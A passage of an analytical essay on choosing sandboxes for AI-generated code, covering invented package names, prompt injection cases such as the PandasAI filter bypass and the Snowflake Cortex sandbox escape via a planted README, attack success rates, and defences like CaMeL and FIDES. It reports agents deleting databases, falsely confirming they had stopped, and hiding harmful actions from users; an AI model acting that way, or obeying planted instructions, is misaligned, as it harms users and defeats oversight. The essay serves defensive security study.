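Usually the installation would fail. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, someone registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but he did not inspect most of the others. He also found that the models still suggest at least 23 package names under which registries had previously removed malware. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach customers of several providers.

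*Names Can Hurt* (August 2026) found worse results for small models that run on a user's own machine. About half of the names these models made up already existed on Python's registry as low-quality packages or lookalikes. This is compatible with Churilov's result because Churilov excluded names that someone had already registered when the model wrote them, while *Names Can Hurt* counted them. Some of its 300 prompts were meant to bait the models into errors, so its results don't describe everyday use. They do show that checking whether a package exists is not enough to make it safe to install.

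Invented package names are a problem for the controlled-source argument because they let an attacker exploit an innocent mistake. Even if all three premises are true, the code can download a stranger's program into a sandbox that the operator chose to contain accidents. The argument's conclusion holds only if the operator controls what the code downloads as well as what the model reads.

### Protection against mistakes

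If code contains only mistakes, the operator needs to limit the resources it can use, what it can change and the damage a wrong change can do. None of this requires a separate guest kernel.

Resource limits stop runaway programs. The container example in Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial allows 512 megabytes of memory, half of one processor and 100 processes, and the company also recommends time limits. With these in place, an endless loop wastes a little computing time but doesn't bring down the host. The limits do not stop the tutorial's image-saving script, which fills the disk while using little memory, so the operator should also cap storage. They do almost nothing to prevent deletion, which is quick and uses few resources.

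Limiting where the code can write is the main protection against deletion. The operator can give the code an empty folder for its results and read-only access to its input files. The limit must apply to the file that a path resolves to, since a junction inside a permitted folder can point outside it. If the September agent had worked in a container that held only the test environment, the links' targets would not have existed there.

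File limits would not have protected PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it through a request to a cloud service. The operator needed a token that could not delete storage, or a provider that required confirmation. Cyera estimates that human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents it studied. That looks optimistic, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. Asking only about irreversible actions should work better than asking about every command, because the testers' attention faded over long runs of harmless prompts.

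Backups limit the damage from whatever gets through, provided the agent can't reach them. The PocketOS backups disappeared with the database, and the Git history in the September case was inside the project that the agent damaged. In November 2026, Claude accidentally deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes while checking page numbers. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The Swedish producers' backup system failed, so they had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. Restoring a backup occasionally is a worthwhile check that it works.

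The operator also needs a way to stop the code without relying on the agent. The user who lost 116 gigabytes asked the agent to stop, and it falsely confirmed that it had. Shutting down a container from the host ends every process inside it, whatever the agent reports.

The simplest protection against invented packages is to install approved versions of the necessary packages in advance and block the public registries. Code that tries to use any other package then stops with an error. This is less convenient for general programming than for routine analysis, where the same few packages cover most tasks.

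### Where the argument holds

The controlled-source argument is sound when the context contains no outside data and the only user is also the person the sandbox protects. The clearest example is an analyst who asks a fixed version of a well-known model to chart their own spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contains only figures they entered, the agent has no web access or memory of other sessions, and the charting package is already installed. There is still a small risk that the model is poisoned, but an attacker has no other obvious way to influence the code. A container with limits on resources and write access is a reasonable sandbox if the spreadsheet is backed up.

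The same analyst's work would no longer meet these conditions if the data gained a column of customer comments, the model read a package's documentation, or a colleague turned the script into a service for the whole company. The operator would need to reconsider the sandbox after each change, and is unlikely to notice every one.

Enforcing a closed context is safer than assuming one. The operator can remove the agent's web tools, block its network access and start each task with an empty memory, so that nobody can add outside text without deliberately changing the setup. Many agents start with access to outside text. The first example in Roucher's description of smolagents, an agent that works out how long a leopard would take to run across a bridge in Paris, has a web search tool.

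## How hostile text in the prompt becomes hostile code

The controlled-source argument fails when an agent reads an outsider's text and the model follows it as an instruction. The operator may then be running an attacker's program in a sandbox designed to contain mistakes.

### From a planted sentence to running code

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example asks an agent to chart the monthly totals with an unfamiliar package. The agent opens the package's README, where an attacker has added a sentence claiming that users must run a setup script before the package will work.

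The agent program can put markers around the file when adding it to the context, to show that the text came from outside, and providers train models to give such text less authority. But the markers are also text, and the model follows them only because it was trained to, so an attacker can imitate them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that forged markers and forged user messages were among the tricks that transferred best between models.

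If the model treats the planted sentence as a real requirement, its next tool call is a command to run the setup script. The agent program runs this like any other command, with the analyst's permissions. The script might send the analyst's access keys to the attacker and then install the charting package, so that the chart appears as expected. The attacker never needs access to the analyst's machine, because misleading a program that has access is enough, as it was with Tymshare's compiler.

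Hostile text can also lead an agent to write a flaw into a program that the operator will run later. Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that people can run on their own machines. His prompts asked for a web server with a backdoor described as a hidden extra feature. With the most effective prompt, the model included the backdoor in 95 of 100 attempts. In 43.5% of attempts, another prompt got the model to write Python that would fetch and run code from Migdal's server. He gave the model these prompts directly, so the rates apply to a model that has already accepted hostile text as a request. A sandbox around the coding session doesn't protect against the backdoor, which does its damage after someone installs the finished program elsewhere.

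### Filtering the code: CVE-2024-12366

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a case where checking code before it ran failed to catch hostile code. The company's AI red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses, was reviewing an internal data analysis tool. The tool used PandasAI, an outside library that lets people ask questions about a table in ordinary language. A language model turned each question into Python. PandasAI filtered the code to block dangerous operations, and the application then ran it in its own environment without isolation.

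The red team wrote a question that contained finished code and got the model to return that code as its answer. The code passed the filter by calling functions in libraries that the approved libraries had loaded. Someone who was only supposed to ask about sales figures could therefore run any command on the machine behind the tool.

Filters of this kind examine code before it runs, but a Python program can assemble a function's name at runtime or reach the function through another object, so the dangerous operation may not appear in the text the filter checks. JFrog's escape from the smolagents interpreter had a similar cause.

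Fixing individual bypasses did not solve the problem. An outside researcher publicly reported a first issue in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and PandasAI's maintainers released a fix the next month, but in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that worked despite the fix. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers have since added an extension that runs the code in a container and a check that uses a language model to assess whether code is safe. NVIDIA thinks attackers can bypass that check too.

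The red team concluded that filters can stop opportunistic attacks but not a determined attacker, and that operators should treat all AI-generated code as untrusted and isolate every run. The case supports the first conclusion, but the second goes further than the team's reasoning, which is that the code is untrusted because the model follows instructions from an untrusted input. By that reasoning, code written from the analyst's own request and figures could still be trusted. NVIDIA recommends its own sandboxing toolkit in the article, so it has a commercial interest in the broader rule.

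### A sandbox the model could switch off

Snowflake, a company that hosts databases, released a coding agent called Cortex Code on 2 February 2026. Three days later the security company PromptArmor reported a serious flaw in it. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes a user who turns on the agent's sandbox and asks for help with an open-source project they found online. An instruction planted at the end of the project's README leads the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

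Two protections should have prevented this. Cortex Code compared each part of a command with a list of safe commands and asked the user about anything else, but it didn't check commands that were nested inside others in a particular way. The model could also request that a command run outside the sandbox, a feature meant for legitimate commands that need the network or other files. Cortex Code should have asked the user about that request too, but the flaw in the command check meant that it didn't, and the script immediately ran outside the sandbox.

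The script then used login tokens that Cortex Code had stored on the machine. PromptArmor showed that the script could copy the user's databases and delete the tables. In one run, a helper agent executed the hostile command, but the main agent then told the user it had found a malicious command and advised against running it.

The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's tests. Snowflake confirmed the flaw and released a fix on 28 February, before the two companies disclosed the flaw in March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-6442*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to improper validation of commands. In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, the developer Willison (2026) writes that he has seen similar lists of safe commands in many agent tools and does not trust them at all.

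The attack used an exit that Snowflake had built into the product and did not break the isolation boundary, so a microVM with the same exit would have failed in the same way. Users could have blocked the escape by turning the exit off in the settings. Any switch that weakens a sandbox therefore needs to be inaccessible to the model, because a model that has accepted hostile instructions will use it.

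### How often injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, and sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on coding agents succeeded less often (2.5%) than attacks on agents that used other tools (4.8%).

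Whether the agent hid its actions doesn't matter when choosing a sandbox, because the code has already run by the time the agent hides anything. Counting harmful actions alone, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not test attacks that develop over several turns.

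Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the model's testing, gives more recent figures. One test used 1,130 attack texts from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but the public services it used to test competitors' models may have had some.

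The system card's coding test is closer to the problem of choosing a sandbox. It used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its texts by trial and error, and allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the success rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4. The same safeguard barely helped Claude Mythos 5, another of the company's models. Its rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

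These figures could be too high or too low for real attackers. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage few real attackers would have. But it had practised against older models, so the test does not show what it could have done after as much practice against Opus 5.

Attack success rates also vary with the agent's task. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. A rate measured on coding may not apply to an agent that also browses the web.

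Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison that covers newer models, shows even larger differences between developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Just switching from one well-known model to another can therefore take an operator from a small risk of injection to near certainty within fifteen attempts.

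### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

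In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

| Type of defence | Example | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that helps the model keep to the user's task | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
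| Training the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | PIGuard | Not comparable | 71% |
| Running the model twice and comparing its actions | MELON | Near zero | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

PIGuard performed best of the four detectors, and the other three failed more than 90% of the time. Successful injections are hard to detect because they can look like ordinary business text. One example claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to block this would also block many real policies.

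On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time, so a defence that survives automated testing may still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and gave attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence scores. Their percentages therefore do not predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. But a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. All 12 defences try to make a model ignore hostile text or try to detect it, so the results do not cover designs that keep such text away from the model that writes the code.

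### What a small chance per attempt adds up to

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort, because one planted web page is a new attempt against every agent that reads it.

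Comparing this formula with published results shows that real attempts are not independent. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The other figures come from Anthropic's system card.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
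|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 58% (23 of 40) |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap tends to grow with the number of attempts. The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% chance. More attempts could never raise the 43% above 50%. In the coding test, about 45 successful attempts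 against Opus 5 came from only 13 scenarios.

Attempts can also resemble each other, and a model that resists one text will probably resist a slightly reworded copy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times.

This helps an operator whose agent is hard to attack, but it makes a successful attack more dangerous, because the attacker can reuse it. In the Gray Swan competition, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small wording changes. The 44 curated attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An operator who runs a thousand copies of the same agent may see no successful injections for months and then many in one day.

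Attackers also learn as they go, which the formula leaves out. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts over the whole competition, but for several models they rose faster for a time, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

### Are models becoming resistant enough?

There is good evidence that newer models resist injection much better, which is one argument that the problem will soon be small enough to ignore. In Anthropic's coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with extended thinking. Professional red-teamers also attacked the models in 129 web-browsing environments, with ten attempts in each, and the success rate fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 in these environments succeeded. The Decoder's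 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* said these results suggested the problem might be close to solved for web browsing, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Developers are also using stronger attackers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play to help OpenAI find and fix weaknesses before release. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, but that generating new attacks during training gave real protection against attacks of the same type in earlier work on image recognition. OpenAI's approach could therefore work better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

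Progress has been uneven, however. Opus 4.6 withstood every attempt in its coding test, yet the later Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time in its own. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had improved, and in both cases an operator who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the risk. Newer or more capable models are not always safer either. Mythos 5 without safeguards failed against 29.7% of browser attacks, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's scientific ability and its resistance to attack, and it could have been due to chance.

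Zero successes in 129 environments is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if attacks would succeed in 2.3% of all environments, a test of 129 would show no successes about one time in twenty. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark includes successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Both sources still indicate that the model is not immune.

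Greater resistance to injection would justify a lighter sandbox only if it made successful injections rare over the whole time an operator runs the agent. Suppose an operator's agents read one hostile text a day, each as effective as Shade's attempts against Opus 5. At a success rate of 0.56% per text, the operator should expect about two successful injections a year, with an 87% chance of at least one. To lower that yearly chance to 1%, the rate per text would have to fall to about one in 36,000. A tester would need roughly 110,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Anthropic's coding test made 8,000 attempts per configuration, and dozens of them succeeded.

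Most hostile text on the web is probably less effective than Shade's, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a typical operator. The evidence would still have to come from attackers who know the safeguards and adapt to them, and cover the operator's own model version and type of work. Nobody has published such a result. The operator has little to gain by waiting for one, because a stronger sandbox is often a small burden by comparison, as Amazon's experience with microVMs suggests.

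### Are injected attacks weaker?

Another reply is that injection will sometimes succeed, but the resulting code will be crude. The attacker can't see the machine, may get only one chance, and has to work through a model that could misunderstand or refuse the request. A human expert with direct access, by contrast, could probe the sandbox for weeks. On this view, an operator only needs protection from clumsy hostile scripts, which a container would provide.

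This is a weak argument because the model doesn't have to write the attack. In NVIDIA's case, the attacker wrote the code and the model only copied it. In Snowflake's, the model wrote one command, which downloaded a script the model had never seen. Migdal's second attack worked in much the same way. The code that runs can therefore be as good as a human expert or a more capable model can make it. It can also explore the sandbox and, if there is a network connection, report back to the attacker, who can then refine the attack.

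Crude code can also do serious harm without escaping. PromptArmor's script used login tokens already on the machine. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park describes a short background program in ChatGPT's sandbox that waits for the user to upload documents and replaces their links with links to phishing sites. Neither attack requires knowledge of kernels, and no isolation boundary would prevent the second, because the program only changes files it can already reach.

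The reply is more persuasive about rare and expensive exploits. An attacker who has found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel would risk exposing it to security researchers by putting an exploit in a public README file. Most planted text will probably be used to exploit published flaws or steal passwords, so an analyst with an up-to-date machine is unlikely to encounter an exploit for an unpublished flaw. A service that holds thousands of tenants' data would be a more valuable target, and an attacker might well use a rare exploit there.

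Models might also refuse to pass on an obvious exploit. In a separate test of Claude Code without injected text, Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests. But an attacker can disguise the code, as NVIDIA's red team did, or have the model download it without reading it. The injection tests described above measured actions such as marking an important email as read or adding a backdoor to a program. They did not measure how often an injected model delivers a working sandbox escape, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much weaker the code is likely to be than an expert's attack.

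To justify a lighter sandbox on these grounds, an operator would have to show that an attacker's finished code can't get into the sandbox, either by download or through the text the model reads. Blocking the network would prevent the download, but the code can still get in through the text as long as the model that writes the code can read what the attacker wrote.

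## Keeping hostile text away from the model that writes the code

If a model writes its program before anyone opens the outside data, an attacker's text cannot influence what the program does. This is the best reply to the injection argument because it holds even though models sometimes follow planted instructions. The design ensures that the model writing the code reads only what the operator gave it, which is the third premise of the controlled-source argument.

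The program still has to process outside data, and some of that work, such as finding the monthly totals in a badly laid-out spreadsheet, needs a language model. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a privileged model that plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside data, and a quarantined model that reads the data but has no tools.

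### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call the quarantined model like a function, giving it text and a question and getting back an answer in a set format, such as an email address.

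An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags, much as in Biba's rule. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, the values and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". One policy denies a password change unless the new password came from the user.

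In CaMeL, the operator's request determines the program's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order), even when the values it uses come from strangers.

Suppose an operator asks for a chart of the monthly totals in a customer's spreadsheet, sent to the analyst. The planner might write:

```
table  = read_spreadsheet("customer_sales")
totals = ask_quarantined("List each month and its total", table)
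chart  = draw_chart(totals)
send_email(to="analyst", attachment=chart)
```

The customer has hidden a comment in the spreadsheet saying that the company's price list must also go to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read this comment before writing its next command. In CaMeL, the interpreter stores the spreadsheet in the variable `table`, tags it as customer data, and never passes its contents to the planner. The quarantined model does read the comment and may be misled by it, but it can only return an answer, and no line of the program sends the price list. That answer and the chart both carry the customer tag. The interpreter allows the email because the recipient came from the operator's request and the analyst may read the customer's data.

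Now suppose the operator asks for the chart to go to the contact person named in the spreadsheet. The planner still writes the program, but the customer's file supplies the recipient. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the email. Without that policy, the chart would go to whatever address the file contained. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program looks up a colleague's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to that address.

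*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the general approach "code-then-execute" and gives CaMeL as an instance. The pattern itself doesn't include CaMeL's tags or policies. In the paper's example, an agent writes a program that reads the day's calendar, formats it and emails it to the user's boss. Someone who tampers with the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still change the email's contents.

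### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. Their version divides each task among several agents. They ran 949 attacks against each model, with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
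| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. The better reason to use CaMeL is that its planner never reads the hostile text and so can't follow its instructions, however persuasive they are.

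The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may reduce it further. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies, so the loss came from having to write the program in advance.

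CaMeL's policies also block some legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies enabled on the original AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In another 22, the program did not do what the user had asked, and a stronger model might do better on these. A policy blocked most of the remaining 26.

### Labels that can fall during a task

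The planner in FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time, so it does not need a complete program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model without making its own context untrusted. It can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and policies block consequential actions such as payments.

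FIDES also has a compromise for when the planner needs only one fact. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no, or for a choice from a fixed list. For example, it could ask whether the dates in a customer's spreadsheet put the day or the month first, and write its code accordingly. The customer could cause a wrong answer but couldn't hide a command in it. An operator may reasonably decide to treat such a limited answer as trusted. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

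In those tests, with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its policies turned off, FIDES still allowed 21, because the planner could open a variable and then act on what it read. With the policies on, none succeeded. Without attacks, FIDES with policies completed 59% of the tasks involving email, calendars and files and 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the ordinary agent, without policies, completed 75% and 98.8%.

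Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this type can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% and use more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it lets the ordinary agent act without the approvals a careful operator would require. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking a person. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks alone, and FIDES finished 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, finished 59.1%.

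PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policies that apply, so that the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but a user who carelessly approves a hostile email lets its author choose all ten actions.

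Operators can already use FIDES, which Microsoft added to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft has also built prototypes with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. In one of its examples, a stranger attacks by opening an issue in a public code repository that asks the agent to post information from a private one. Labels suit this case because the request is untrusted and only certain readers are allowed to see the information.

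### What hostile data can still change

Trusted control flow does not make the results correct. The customer in the spreadsheet example could cause the quarantined model to report false totals, giving the analyst a misleading chart. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, describes a more serious attack in which the quarantined model reads private notes along with hostile text and copies the notes into its reply, which the program then sends as planned. The attacker leaks the notes without adding a step to the program. Tags can stop this if a policy checks who may read the reply.

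Untrusted values are most dangerous when the program treats them as code. If the planner writes a line that installs whichever package a README recommends, whoever wrote the README chooses what runs on the operator's machine, even though the line itself is trusted. A policy for any tool that runs commands or installs software should therefore reject untrusted values, or the operator should confine that step as if an attacker had written it.

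Hostile data can also determine which of the planner's prewritten actions run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner's programs include steps for closing cookie notices, which appear on many websites. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the planner's own instruction to click on the notice takes the agent to the attacker's site.

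CaMeL's tags can miss this type of influence. Suppose a program normally sends a report to the analyst, but changes the recipient to the manager if a customer's file contains the word "urgent". If the word is absent, the program skips the line that changes the recipient, so the recipient keeps its trusted tag even though the file helped determine it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this gap and notes that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete. The damage is limited in this example because the planner supplied both names. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks conditions as well as values, though the analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does not cover it.

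Systems with several agents have a further weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which each agent used CaMeL separately. A main agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The main agent put the summary inside its request, so the notification agent's planner read text from the database as if it came from its user. An instruction planted in the database then made the notification agent email the applicants' details to an outsider as well. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way.

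Their solution sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench averaged only 3.2 percentage points below that of separate copies of CaMeL. Coding agents often hand work to helper agents, as Snowflake's did, so an operator has to protect those handovers too.

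### Why coding agents are difficult to protect this way

By Costa and colleagues' percentages, the right sequence of actions depends on what the data says in about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Only four of those are among the 60 travel, email, calendar and file tasks. The other 16 are among the 37 banking and Slack tasks, many of which ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks most of these banking tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended, because an attacker could control an agent that takes instructions from an untrusted file.

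Much programming has the same structure. An agent fixing a failed test reads an error message, opens the file it refers to, changes a line and reads the next error. Any of this text may come from an outside source, and the agent can't write the fix before reading it. Most of the tasks that CaMeL failed in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly needed an extra step that became apparent only after an earlier step had returned a result.

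A planner can try to prepare for every possibility. Foerster and colleagues did this for computer use, and their programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, versus 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that a typical run never used. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the protection. This approach would probably work less well for general programming, because error messages and unfamiliar source files vary more than cookie notices and login pages.

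The planner could instead ask the quarantined model to write the correction, then save and test it without reading it, which keeps hostile text out of the planner's own instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual LLM pattern, but not code-then-execute, as suitable for a software engineering agent. But the correction still comes from a model that has read an outsider's words, and testing it means running it. With this separation, the operator knows which code needs the stronger sandbox, but that code is still untrusted.

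### Policies and the planner's own mistakes

Someone has to decide which data to trust and write a policy for each tool. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL security policies for tools that change something in AgentDojo's four simulated environments. A real company has many more tools, and its rules have exceptions. A policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would stop the hidden comment in the spreadsheet, but it would also block requested replies to customers at the addresses in their emails. If the operator relaxes the policy to allow those replies, an attacker can use the same exception.

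A planner that reads only trusted text can still write a harmful program. Nikolaou and colleagues asked a model to disconnect a computer that might have been hacked and to skip the usual approval because time was short. The model wrote a program that did both, and a simplified version of CaMeL allowed it because no untrusted value was involved. Their own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against rules about the order of actions before running any of it, and rejected this one for skipping required steps. They chose rules that CaMeL's policies were not built to express, so the test shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters. CaMeLoT catches only mistakes that someone has written a rule against.

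Writing the program in advance can make some mistakes harder to notice. In several of the AssetOpsBench runs, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine, so it returned data for similar dates or a similar machine. The main program had no step to check for this and continued with the wrong data.

These systems also do not protect against a hostile user, whose requests they treat as trusted, or against a backdoor that an ordinary request can trigger.

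### Which programs can have trusted control flow

A program can have trusted control flow if the planner knows in advance what steps the task needs, or can list the alternatives.

| Task | Can the planner write the program first? | What an outsider can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chart the monthly totals in a customer's spreadsheet | Yes | The numbers in the chart |
| Add a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one | Yes, with a yes-or-no check | Whether the program adds a meeting, and its details |
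| Import a file that uses one of several known layouts | Yes, with a choice from a list | Which of the layouts the program uses, and the imported data |
| Follow the payment instructions in a bill | No, unless a person approves the bill first | The payment |
| Fix a failed test in a stranger's project | No | The code itself |

For the first three tasks, the program deserves the operator label even though its data doesn't. CaMeL still runs it in a restricted interpreter because the protection depends on every action passing through the policy check. In ordinary Python, a program could open a file or contact a server directly, without the interpreter checking the tags. CaMeL's version therefore leaves out many of Python's features. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the remaining features still make it difficult to guarantee where information can go, and recommends a language designed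 for security.

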